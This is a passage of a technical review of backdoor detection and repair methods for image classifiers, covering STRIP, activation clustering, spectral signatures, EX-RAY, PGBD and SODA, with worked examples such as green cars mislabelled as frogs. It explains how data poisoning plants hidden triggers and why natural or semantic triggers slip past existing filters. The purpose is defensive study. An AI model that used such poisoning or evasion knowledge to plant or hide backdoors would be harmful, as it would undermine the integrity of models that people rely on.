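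The basic search also assumes that the trigger works on every class, whereas the green-car backdoor works only on cars. To find a backdoor with one victim class, the defender has to search every ordered pair of labels. With N labels, that takes N(N − 1) searches, plus N for triggers that work on every class, for a total of N². CIFAR-10 needs 100 searches and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, needs a million.

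Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, reduce this computation by choosing which search to continue after each round, much as a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their scanner, K-Arm, first discards pairs for which the model rarely gives the target label a high score. It runs each remaining search for two rounds, then usually continues the one whose trigger is shrinking fastest or is already smallest. In 30% of rounds it picks a search at random, so that one that starts slowly can still be continued.

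K-Arm also tries to tell planted triggers from genuine features that act like them, such as a dog's nose pasted on a cat. Shen and colleagues argue that such features work in both directions, because a small change can turn either of two similar classes into the other. A planted trigger usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches for triggers in both directions and compares their sizes. On models from rounds two to four of the TrojAI competition, with coloured polygons as triggers, this check raised accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%.

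The check seems sound for cats and dogs, but not every natural link may be symmetric. Adding a small tennis ball to a photo of a dog can change the predicted label to "tennis ball", but a patch that changes the label of a close-up of a tennis ball to "dog" may have to be larger. The check also helps only if the scanner has already found a small trigger. Shen and colleagues leave large triggers out of scope, including image filters and the combined objects used by Lin and colleagues.

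### Mixing an input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, examine single inputs while the model is in use. They blend the incoming image with N other images, one at a time, and look at the model's answers. A picture of an "8" blended with a "3" or a "5" should give varying and uncertain answers. If the "8" bears a sticker that always produces "7", the model keeps answering "7" with confidence. The score is the average entropy of the answers,

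H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_{n,i} log₂ y_{n,i}

where y_{n,i} is the probability that the model gives to class i for the nth mixture. Strictly, H measures how unsure the model is about each mixture, not whether the answers agree, but the two went together in their experiments. The defender computes H for clean images, chooses a threshold that, for example, 1% of them fall below, and treats any input below it as suspect.

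With N = 100, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images for each of two triggers, at a threshold that rejected 0.5% of clean images. It also made no errors when the trigger was a faint cartoon cat spread over the whole picture. So unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP doesn't require a small trigger, only one that affects the model's prediction more than the rest of the image does.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on certain classes. Green paint on a car is one such trigger. When a green car is blended with a white ship, the colour fades and the ship's outline covers the wheels. The model may then be as unsure as it is about any other mixture, so STRIP would not flag the green car. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) extends the idea to models that locate several objects in a picture. It varies the foreground and background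 and measures how much the model's confidence changes.

### Clusters and outliers in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples themselves. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reason that a poisoned network labels a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit" for different reasons, and that its activations should show this. Their algorithm has six steps:

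1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example.
3. Group the examples by label.
4. Within each group, reduce the activations to ten numbers per example by independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other.
5. Split the group into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the examples are as close as possible to the nearer one.
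6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for clean data. A quick check is to compare the clusters' sizes. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the clusters held 15% and 85% of the examples, whereas clean classes split more evenly, at most 30% to 70%. Chen and colleagues preferred a slower check, in which they trained a new network without the suspect cluster and had it classify the excluded examples. They considered the cluster poisoned if the network gave one other label to more of these examples than it gave the recorded label.

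This check would probably catch the green cars if the clustering had isolated them, because a network that had never seen a green car labelled "frog" would likely classify one as a car. It would also flag a tired labeller's mistakes, but not the cats in hats.

On handwritten digits with artificial triggers in 10% of each class, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It did nearly as well when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, even though the clusters could have separated the digits instead of the poisoned and clean examples. They suggest that the network had no reason to learn the differences between digits that shared a label.

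Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in which poisoned examples lie far from the rest. Suppose that n training examples share a label and that R(x_i) is the representation of example i, a vector of d activations. The method subtracts the average representation R̄ from each and stacks the results as the rows of an n × d matrix M. It then computes the top right singular vector v of M, the unit vector along which the examples vary most. Each example gets the outlier score

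τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

The defender chooses ε, an upper bound on the share of examples that are poisoned. They then remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as ε allows for, and retrain the model from scratch. Because the method removes this many examples from every class, it cleans the data without showing whether there was an attack.

Poisoned examples affect v because a group far from the average adds variance in its own direction. If the clean and poisoned averages differ by a vector δ, the added variance is ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖². Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups, apart from a small share of each, if

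‖δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. Thirty green cars among 5,000 frogs make up only 0.6% of the class, which raises the distance to about 32σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still succeed at shorter distances. But it shows why rare triggers are harder to find, and why variation among the clean examples matters so much.

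In CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each marked with a single coloured pixel or a small shape, to a class of 5,000. Their method often removed all the poisoned pictures. Even in a run that missed 57 of 250, retraining cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%. The rate for a network trained on clean data was 1.2%.

### Green cars in two dimensions

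Both methods can fail on a natural trigger, as an invented example shows. The representation has two coordinates. The first is colour, from brown (negative) to green (positive), and the second measures car-like features, including any sticker. A class labelled "frog" contains 950 frogs and 50 planted cars. The frogs are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 in colour and 1 in car-like features.

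In the first case, the planted cars have a sticker. The sticker is useless for recognising frogs but predicts the false label perfectly, so the network learns a strong response to it and places the cars near (0, 20). The cars raise the variance of the second coordinate from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² = 20, well above the variance of 9 for colour, so the vector v points along the second coordinate. The cars score about (20 − 1)² = 361, while a typical frog scores about 1. Removing the 75 highest-scoring pictures removes every car, and k-means also puts the cars in their own cluster.

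If green cars replace them, the network may need only a modest adjustment to fit the false labels, because it already treats green as evidence for "frog". Suppose it places the cars near (4, 3). Colour still has by far the largest variance, at just under 10, so v points almost exactly along the colour axis. The cars score about 16, but about 175 frogs score higher, some because they are very green and others because they are very brown, since the score is a square. The 75 pictures removed are therefore all frogs, and the 50 cars stay. K-means separates greenish frogs from brownish ones and leaves the cars among the greenish. Rescaling the two axes to equal variance doesn't help, because with these numbers dividing the frogs still reduces the total squared distance more than isolating the cars.

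Colour poses a similar problem for Neural Cleanse. Changing a car's colour alters many pixels, so it doesn't provide the small change that a sticker does.

The outcome depends on where the network puts the green cars, which only experiments can show. The network must still tell most cars from frogs, so it may keep the green ones near (4, 20), where both filters would find them. Chen and colleagues expect something like this, because poisoned examples resemble their true class. But their argument that networks ignore variation within a class is weaker for colour than for merged digits, since colour also helps to tell frogs from other animals.

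### Jeans, doormats and wheels

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, ran such an experiment with everyday objects. Photographing objects together is slow, so they searched two existing image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that already appear together. They drew a graph in which each point is a kind of object and each line is weighted by the number of images that contain both objects it connects. An object with many strong links, such as jeans, can serve as a trigger because it often appears with many other objects.

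They then picked classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with each other. For jeans in Open Images, these included guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses. Pictures of a guitar without jeans kept the label "guitar", and pictures with both got the target label. If the classes had often appeared together, the network could have tied the target label to a second object instead of the jeans. They edited none of the images, so these backdoors meet both of Sun and colleagues' conditions. The other triggers in the defence tests were a chain-link fence, a doormat and jeans from ImageNet, and a wheel and a chair from Open Images.

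The attacks were weaker and more costly than typical sticker attacks. On Open Images, the poisoned networks assigned 68% of trigger images to the target class, and their clean accuracy was 72%, against 79% without a backdoor. On ImageNet the success rate was 58%, and clean accuracy fell from 81% to 70%. Wenger and colleagues then tried four defences on six of these datasets:

| Defence | What it relies on | Average result |
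|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The trigger is small | Flagged the right target in 16% of models |
| STRIP | The trigger outweighs the rest of the image | Found 4% of the poisoned data |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned examples form a cluster | Found 9.7% of the poisoned data |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned examples lie far out in one direction | Found 65% of the poisoned data |

With about ten labels per model, picking one at random would find the target about 10% of the time, so Neural Cleanse did little better than chance. The other three figures measure only the share of poisoned data found. The 65% is hard to judge without the number of clean images wrongly flagged, because a filter that discarded two thirds of the data at random would find about as much.

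When Wenger and colleagues removed the flagged data, including that 65% of the poison, and retrained, attack accuracy fell by only 4% on average. They don't explain this, but it is probably due largely to the amount of poison that remained. Their main experiments used ten classes, at least 250 clean images per class and a training set that was 20% poisoned. With exactly 250 clean images per class, that means 625 poisoned images. If the defence tests used the same settings, removing 65% of these left about 220, nearly as many as the clean images of the target class.

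In the run where Tran and colleagues' method missed 57 images, the filter removed 77% of the poison, not much more than 65%, yet the attack collapsed. The 57 remaining images were a tiny minority beside 5,000 correctly labelled ones, and their trigger was a single pixel that the network had learned only imperfectly even from 250 examples. Whether an attack survives filtering depends on whether the remaining examples are enough to teach the network the rule, which the share removed doesn't determine.

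Natural triggers may also need fewer examples. Wenger and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which probably had features that respond to jeans or wheels. Such a network only has to learn to connect the trigger with a new label. The variety of the poisoned images may also have helped them escape filtering. Images of jeans beside a horse and jeans beside a guitar may lie in different directions from the class average, so a filter that uses one direction can remove one group and leave the other.

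Part of the failure may come from the amount of poison in these settings, not from the natural trigger. If 625 poisoned images joined 250 clean ones under the target label, 71% of that class was poisoned. Spectral signatures assume a poisoned share below one half, and two of the ways to pick out the poisoned cluster, by size and by how well the clusters separate, assume that it is the smaller one. This objection doesn't apply to Neural Cleanse or STRIP, neither of which analyzes the training data. A restriction to one victim class can't explain STRIP's 4%, because the jeans were meant to work on every class in the dataset. More likely, the trigger often failed even in unmixed pictures, and blending weakened it further.

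### How often representations separate

Other experiments show that separation depends on the attack. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that poisoned and clean examples separate under a diverse set of existing attacks, then presents attacks that suppress the separation and make the defences perform poorly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that representations also separate poorly with an artificial trigger that isn't designed to suppress separation, a single pixel on CIFAR-10. However, Tran and colleagues included single pixels among their triggers and still removed most of the poison, so the choice of filter and the details of the attack also matter.

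The accidental backdoors in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* are closer to natural triggers, because nobody trained the models to respond to them. Activation clustering could not tell sets of clean images from sets that also contained backdoor examples. Many clean sets had higher silhouette scores, which measure how well two clusters fit the data, than the mixed sets. However, the backdoor examples had never been in the training data, so the result is better evidence of how an accidental trigger behaves than of how well the method finds poison in a dataset.

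Researchers still use and refine these filters. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the method for models that process code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it in federated learning. *SCRUB-FL* makes the old assumption explicit: the trigger gives poisoned examples a shared feature, which aligns their representations more closely with one another than with clean examples of the class. This assumption holds less well for green cars, because the frogs share their color.

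A method's success against sticker triggers is weak evidence that it can detect semantic backdoors. Abbasi and colleagues call spectral and activation filters effective against many mislabelled, patch-style poisons, and list semantic triggers as a separate type. Berta and colleagues review a group of backdoor detectors and point out that none had been evaluated on semantic backdoors.

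## Comparing internal features between classes

Filters that look for outliers within a class can miss green cars labelled as frogs. Two other methods compare a network's responses to different classes. EX-RAY checks whether a suspicious trigger relies on the features that normally separate two classes. Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) tries to repair a backdoored model by discouraging its responses from shifting from one class towards another, but it doesn't detect backdoors.

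### EX-RAY's symmetry test

Neural Cleanse and similar scanners flag a model if they can reconstruct a small trigger for it, but planted triggers can be large and clean models can have small natural ones. *EX-RAY* describes a clean ImageNet model that labeled 78% of hummingbird pictures "junco" when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, was added to them. A scanner that accepts larger triggers misses fewer backdoors but raises more false alarms. The largest planted triggers in round two of the TrojAI competition covered 3,200 pixels. With its size limit set that high, the ABS scanner could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

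Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, the 2022 conference version of the same work, look instead at which features a trigger activates. They assume that a backdoor produces the target label through features that don't belong to the target class. The defender needs the model and a few clean pictures of each class, for example ten. The test has four steps:

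1. A scanner such as ABS or Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger t that makes the model assign pictures of a victim class V to a target class T.
2. EX-RAY finds the smallest set of neurons in one hidden layer that distinguishes clean pictures of V from clean pictures of T. This set is the mask M₁.
3. It finds the smallest set that distinguishes clean pictures of V from the same pictures with the trigger added. This is M₂.
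4. If M₁ and M₂ largely overlap, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. It flags the model if any reconstructed trigger fails this test.

A set of neurons distinguishes two pictures if swapping their activations at those neurons also swaps the model's answers. Let g(x) be the activations of picture x in the chosen layer, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into an answer. The mask M has a 1 for each neuron to swap and a 0 for each neuron to leave alone. For pictures x_V and x_T, it must satisfy

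h(g(x_V) · (1 − M) + g(x_T) · M) = T

h(g(x_T) · (1 − M) + g(x_V) · M) = V

and contain as few neurons as possible. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two people whose faces differ only in the nose. Swapping the noses swaps the names that a face recogniser gives. Swapping the mouths as well would do no harm, but it isn't necessary, so the mouth stays out of the mask.

An exact search for the smallest mask takes too long, so EX-RAY also allows values between 0 and 1, which mix the two activations. An optimiser starts with a mask of all ones and shrinks it while trying to keep both conditions true across many pairs of pictures. EX-RAY then calls the trigger natural if

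Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where the sums run over the neurons. Suppose that a layer has four neurons and M₁ = (1, 0.5, 0, 0). A trigger with M₂ = (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of 1.3, which exceeds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so it counts as natural. One with M₂ = (0.1, 0, 1, 0.4) has an overlap of only 0.1 and counts as planted. Because the optimiser is imprecise, EX-RAY also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job, with the intended answers in more than 80% of cases.

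The test has to work in both directions because a trigger can turn a picture of V into T by suppressing V's features without adding any of T's. In one clean TrojAI model, Liu and colleagues computed one-way masks, which only had to turn V into T. These two masks shared only one neuron, so the model would have looked backdoored, whereas the two-way masks overlapped widely.

Measuring only how close triggered pictures come to the target class works less well. In the pair of models that *EX-RAY* examines, the planted trigger brought pictures closer to the target class (a distance of 0.59) than the natural one did (0.74), the opposite of what one would expect.

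### The antlers and the triangle

Liu and colleagues illustrate the test with two CIFAR-10 models. In one, the attacker had added the faint reflection of a triangular sign to pictures, with "airplane" as the target class. ABS reconstructed a trigger with triangular features, which had little in common with the features of airplanes, so EX-RAY flagged the model. In the other model, which was clean, ABS reconstructed a trigger for "deer" that resembled antlers. Antlers help to distinguish deer from other animals, so EX-RAY cleared the model.

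Like any detector, EX-RAY needs an assumption, in this case that a planted trigger doesn't consist of features that distinguish the target class from the victim class. This helps with antlers, but a trigger that counts as natural under this assumption isn't necessarily a genuine feature. If the defender's clean pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, M₁ may well include neurons that respond to water. EX-RAY would then treat a patch of water as a natural trigger, although water isn't a valid reason for the label. The test also can't distinguish an attacker's deliberate mislabelling from the same mistakes made accidentally by a labeller.

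### Detection rates and false alarms

Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on three attacks whose triggers can be too large for ordinary scanners. Lin and colleagues' composite attack combines familiar objects. The reflection attack is the one with the triangle. In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker never shows the trigger during training, but alters pictures of the target class so that their activations resemble those of pictures with the trigger. The table gives the share of models that each method classified correctly.

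| Attack | Models | ABS alone | ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 100 backdoored and 100 clean, on five datasets | 58–70% | 83–88% |
| Reflection | 111 backdoored and 37 clean, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 55–68% | 80–85% |
| Hidden trigger | 17 backdoored and 17 clean, on ImageNet | 68% | 85% |

These are clear improvements, but the remaining false alarms would matter in practice. For the composite attack on CIFAR-10, EX-RAY caught 17 of 20 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 20 clean ones. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, EX-RAY would raise about 17 false alarms for each backdoored model it caught at those rates.

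In a larger test, on the TrojAI round-two models, 276 models had backdoors triggered by coloured polygons and 552 were clean. ABS alone detected 254 of the backdoored models but also flagged 218 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 19 but also reduced the correct detections to 198. Across rounds two to four and a small set of ImageNet models, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections. The 100% comes from the ImageNet set, where ABS had flagged seven of 17 clean models.

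Liu and colleagues chose the largest permitted trigger size for each round after studying results on these same models, which probably inflates the figures slightly. The competition's organisers also ran EX-RAY on models that the entrants could not see. On those models, its area under the ROC curve was about 0.90 in all three rounds, compared with 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 for ABS alone. (This area is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.) The improvement therefore doesn't depend on tuning the method to the test models.

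EX-RAY can check only the triggers that another scanner finds. With Neural Cleanse in place of ABS, it detected only half of the 20 CIFAR-10 models with reflection backdoors, and overall accuracy was 68%. A user can loosen the scanner's limit on trigger size and use EX-RAY to discard the extra false alarms, but this doesn't help if the scanner still misses the trigger.

### A trigger that belongs to the target class

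An attacker who knows how EX-RAY works can choose a trigger from the target class. Liu and colleagues tested this by using pieces of a dog picture as triggers for the label "dog". EX-RAY detected all ten backdoored models with pieces of 80 or 120 pixels, eight of ten at 160 pixels, and five of ten at 200. They argue that using the largest piece hardly amounts to an attack, because it caused even clean models to label 70% of pictures "dog".

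That reply doesn't apply to the green cars. Many frogs are green, but a clean classifier would still recognise most green cars as cars. An attacker who plants the rule therefore gains misclassifications that a clean model would not make, even though the trigger is a feature the target class already has.

Suppose a scanner reconstructs a trigger that turns cars green, so that M₂ contains the neurons that respond to green. EX-RAY's result then depends on M₁. If the smallest swap between cars and frogs includes the colour neurons, M₂ lies largely inside M₁ and EX-RAY wrongly clears the model. If swapping the shape neurons is enough, M₁ excludes the colour neurons and EX-RAY flags the model. Either outcome seems possible, and it may vary between networks.

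Liu and colleagues did not test such a trigger. *EX-RAY* calls its composite, reflection and hidden-trigger attacks semantic because their triggers are objects or natural features, but in these experiments the attacker edits the picture. The attacks therefore fail Sun and colleagues' second condition, so high detection rates on them are only indirect evidence about detecting a backdoor triggered by green cars.

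Liu and colleagues also compared how hard planted and natural backdoors are to remove. They took five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models and trained each to ignore the triggers that a scanner had reconstructed. After this training, the average size of the trigger that a scanner could find in the backdoored models rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. In the clean models, the size rose only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Ten models is a small sample, but the result makes sense because the natural trigger uses features that the model needs for its task, so removing it does more damage.

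### Repairing a model with class prototypes

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair a model without first reconstructing the trigger. The method builds on concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 to measure how much a concept influences a model. To get the vector for "striped", one records a hidden layer's activations for striped and other pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. If moving a picture's activations slightly along this vector raises the score for "zebra", the model is using stripes as evidence for zebras. Gupta and colleagues later used such vectors to retrain models to rely less on an unwanted concept.

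A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't collect pictures of it, and so can't compute its concept activation vector. PGBD uses the direction from each class to the target class as a substitute. The prototype P_c of a class c is a typical vector of activations for its clean pictures, which Amula and colleagues compute as the average of three cluster centres. If t is the target class, the vector for class c is

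V_c = P_t − P_c

For the green-car backdoor, V_car points from the cars towards the frogs. Amula and colleagues compared these vectors with the shifts that known triggers caused, and found that they pointed in similar directions in the last convolutional layer. PGBD therefore needs triggered pictures to move towards the target class, but doesn't need them to form a cluster.

The defender then trains the model further on a small clean set, usually 5% of the size of the training data, with the loss

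L = L_o + λL_s

L_o is the ordinary classification loss, L_s penalises movement towards the target, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a picture x of class c with activations a(x), the calculation starts from the squared distance to the class prototype:

L_p = ‖a(x) − P_c‖²

L_s = (∇L_p · V_c) / (‖∇L_p‖ ‖V_c‖)

The second formula, L_s, is the cosine of the angle between the gradient of L_p and the direction to the target. The gradient with respect to the activations is 2(a(x) − P_c), which points from the prototype to the picture's activations. So L_s is 1 if the picture deviates from its class directly towards the target, 0 if it deviates perpendicular to that direction, and −1 if it deviates directly away from the target.

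Suppose the car prototype is at (0, 0) and the frog prototype is at (10, 0). A car at (3, 4) is 5 units from the car prototype and 3 units along the line toward the frog prototype, so its penalty is 3/5 = 0.6. If further training moves it to (0, 5), the penalty falls to 0, although the car is still 5 units from its prototype.

The clean set may contain no green cars, but ordinary cars also vary, and some have features slightly closer to those of frogs, perhaps because there is grass in the picture. The penalty weakens the features responsible, and if these include the network's response to green, it weakens the backdoor too. Amula and colleagues give a similar explanation, that even clean pictures provide some gradient toward the target. However, these pictures may not activate the features that the trigger uses, so the repair has to be tested experimentally.

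PGBD discourages movement towards the target class whatever the cause, so it doesn't have to determine whether a link was planted. But it can also weaken genuine features, which may reduce clean accuracy. Raising λ lowers both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. Computing the directions using a large pre-trained image model preserves more accuracy but makes the repair slightly less complete.

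### Sunglasses, tattoos and masks

For their semantic attacks, Amula and colleagues used a public collection of celebrity photographs and selected ten people for each trigger. The sunglasses were already in the photographs, but the tattoo and the masks were added with Snapchat filters, so only the sunglasses meet the condition that nobody modifies the input. The table compares PGBD with FT-SAM, which also repairs a model by further training and was the next best method on these faces by the researchers' overall score. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

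| Trigger | Before repair | FT-SAM | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.2%, 93.3% | 26.0%, 89.4% | 5.0%, 71.7% |
| Tattoo | 72.1%, 78.4% | 9.2%, 92.3% | 2.4%, 86.5% |
| Masks | 99.7%, 69.2% | 48.2%, 75.9% | 3.3%, 63.5% |

PGBD left the weakest backdoor in all three cases. But accuracy fell the most, by almost 22 percentage points, with the only natural, unedited trigger. The model misidentified about 7% of ordinary faces before the repair and 28% afterwards. With the tattoo, accuracy rose under both methods, probably because the original model was undertrained and benefited from more training.

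The overall score averages the share of the attack that a method removes and the share of clean accuracy that it keeps, with no credit for gains in accuracy. For sunglasses, PGBD scores 0.86 and FT-SAM 0.83. The scores are close, but the methods make different trade-offs. FT-SAM leaves about a quarter of the attacks working but lowers accuracy by only four points. PGBD might therefore be the better choice for controlling entry to a building, but probably not for sorting holiday photographs.

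Two details of the setup make the face results less certain. The appendix to an earlier preprint, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), gives an average of 53 pictures per person for sunglasses and 41 for the other triggers. If the usual 5% rule applied, the clean set for sunglasses had fewer than 30 pictures in total, covering ten people. The appendix also lists settings that vary by trigger, such as λ = 25 for sunglasses and λ = 10 for the tattoo, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which to choose.

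### Repair without a known target

The base version of PGBD requires the target class t, which Amula and colleagues propose finding with Neural Cleanse. They consider the target it predicts reliable even when the trigger it reconstructs is inaccurate. That may be true of stickers, but Neural Cleanse rarely found the right target when Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested it with everyday objects as triggers. If it picks the wrong class, PGBD computes all its vectors towards that class and may leave the backdoor largely intact. The results in the table assume a known target, so they don't measure this risk.

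A variant called NT-PGBD works without identifying the target class, by treating every class as the target in turn. For the faces, it makes four passes through the clean data with one person as the target, then moves to the next. Amula and colleagues argue that the turns spent on the wrong classes do no harm, because they only keep the class prototypes well separated.

The variant removes the backdoor, with the attack success rate falling to 1.7% for sunglasses and 3.8% for the tattoo. However, the extra turns don't appear harmless on faces. Clean accuracy fell to 63.3% for sunglasses, eight points below the base version, and to 74.3% for the tattoo, 12 points below it. For masks, the paper gives an attack success rate of 0.414% and an accuracy of 53.97%. The preprint's appendix lists the same two numbers for a different attack on CIFAR-100, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

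NT-PGBD also takes longer when there are many classes, since each needs at least one pass. Amula and colleagues used 30 passes for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. To save time, they suggest cycling only through the classes that a scanner such as Neural Cleanse ranks as the most likely targets. The defender would then depend again on a scanner that often fails on natural triggers, although the right class would only have to be on the shortlist.

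A third variant of the repair uses the trigger reconstructed by the scanner, computing each direction from clean pictures to the same pictures with that trigger added. On masks, it left an attack success rate of 56.7%, and Amula and colleagues attribute its poor results on semantic attacks to the reconstruction. For masks, the repair worked better with the plain direction between two classes than with the reconstructed trigger.

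### Whether PGBD was the first defence

Sun and colleagues described SODA, which appeared at a security conference in August 2024, as the first work to focus on detecting and removing semantic backdoors. Amula and colleagues call PGBD the first defence against semantic attacks, but their preprint appeared in March 2025 and their paper that October. They don't cite SODA or include it among the five other methods in their main comparison.

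Differing definitions explain part of this. Amula and colleagues define a semantic trigger as something realistic that fits into the scene, such as sunglasses, a hat or a tattoo. Sun and colleagues' narrower definition excludes the tattoo and mask experiments, because a filter modified the pictures. SODA's experiments don't include the celebrity faces, so Amula and colleagues can fairly claim the first defence on that dataset, which they created.

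But the broader claim fails even on their own definition. A green car is realistic and fits naturally among car photographs, and SODA detects and repairs models with that backdoor. SODA also works with a finished model and a small clean set, as PGBD does, so the two could have been compared. Without that comparison, the two papers don't show which method would repair a given model better. PGBD's results are for objects worn on or added to faces, and it has not been shown to remove a trigger such as colour without also damaging the classes that legitimately depend on it.

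## SODA: measuring how neurons cause predictions

PGBD needs another method to identify the target class, or it must treat each class as the target in turn. SODA, by Sun and colleagues, identifies both the target class and the victim class before repairing the model, mainly by altering hidden neurons one at a time and measuring how much each class score changes.

The defender has a network that somebody else trained, and can read its weights and run it. She also has the small clean set described earlier, which may not contain any examples of the trigger. SODA looks only for backdoors with one victim class and one target class. If it finds one, it reports the pair, constructs pictures that set off the backdoor and retrains a few of the weights.

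The running example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its training data, MNIST-M, show digits on backgrounds cut from colour photographs. Sun and colleagues relabelled every 8 on a blue background as a 3, then trained the network. It classified 98.2% of clean pictures correctly and 98.3% of the 8s on blue backgrounds as 3s.

### Adding one to a neuron

Let x be the activation of one hidden neuron and y_c the score for class c. The causal attribution of the neuron to the class is

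CA = |E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)]|, where x′ = ax + b

E stands for the average over a sample of clean pictures, and neither a nor b may be zero. Sun and colleagues set both to 1, which adds 1 to the neuron's activation. For each picture in the sample, the program runs the network with this change and records the class scores. It then compares the average scores with those from the unchanged network.

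The offset b is needed because the clean pictures don't contain the trigger. Suppose one neuron responds only to green cars and contributes three times its activation to the "frog" score. On clean pictures without green cars, its activation is 0, so deleting the neuron or multiplying its activation by any number changes nothing. Adding 1 to the activation raises the "frog" score by 3, which reveals the connection.

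Older causal measures set a neuron to many values and average the results. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used such a measure to repair networks with defects such as unfairness or backdoors. Such measures take longer to compute, and they usually draw the values from the neuron's range on the available pictures. If a neuron is always 0 on those pictures, that range contains only 0, so the measure can't show how activating the neuron would affect predictions.

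To check whether the attributions identify the right neurons, Sun and colleagues used triggered pictures, which a real defender would not have. They called a neuron "guilty" if its activation stood out on triggered pictures but not on clean ones, and "benign" if the reverse was true. They then computed attributions from clean pictures alone and selected the neurons with outstanding attributions to the target class. On average across the 14 backdoored networks, this method selected 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of the benign ones. Influence estimation, which compares the network's output with and without a neuron, selected only 63.2% of the guilty neurons and 76.4% of the benign ones.

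### Finding the target class

For each class, SODA lists the attributions of all the neurons in the last hidden layer as the class's profile. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between this profile and the average profile of all the other classes. The correlation is 1 if the two profiles rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. SODA does this separately with clean pictures from each source class, then averages the results to give each possible target class one number. An unusually low number suggests a backdoor.

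Suppose a layer has four neurons. The average profile of the other classes is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), and a clean network's profile for "frog" is (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8), so the correlation is 0.98. Suppose that, after poisoning, the first neuron responds to green cars and strongly increases the network's output for "frog". Its attribution rises from 0.3 to 0.9, which reduces the correlation to 0. A real layer has many more neurons, so the attacker's rule has to change many attributions, or a few by a lot, before the correlation falls noticeably.

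In the digit network, the correlations are as follows, from highest to lowest:

| Digit | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The value for 3 looks low. SODA tests whether it is low enough to be an outlier using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. Wang and colleagues apply the same kind of test to the sizes of reconstructed triggers.

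The median of the ten correlations is 0.68, and the median distance from it is 0.035, or 0.052 after multiplying by 1.4826. Digit 3 lies 0.23 below the median, so its anomaly index is 0.23 / 0.052, or about 4.4. Digit 8 has the next lowest correlation, with an index of 1.5. At a threshold of 2, SODA correctly flags only digit 3.

### Finding the victim class

The second step needs no intervention. SODA takes clean pictures of each remaining class and averages the scores that the network gives them for the target class. In the digit network, the average score for "3" is as follows:

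| True digit | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "3" | 1.67 | 1.08 | 0.24 | −0.29 | −1.11 | −1.37 | −2.12 | −2.27 | −2.55 |

The 8s have the highest score, so SODA identifies 8 as the victim class. Sun and colleagues explain that the network learned the false rule from blue 8s, so both the blue background and the shape of an 8 now count towards a prediction of "3".

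But 8s also look like 3s, and so do 5s, which have the second-highest score. A clean network might well produce the same ranking. SODA checks for naturally similar classes by assuming that natural similarity works in both directions, so pictures of 3s would also score highly for "8". However, it applies this check only when it has found more than one possible victim. The example would be more convincing with scores from a clean digit network for comparison.

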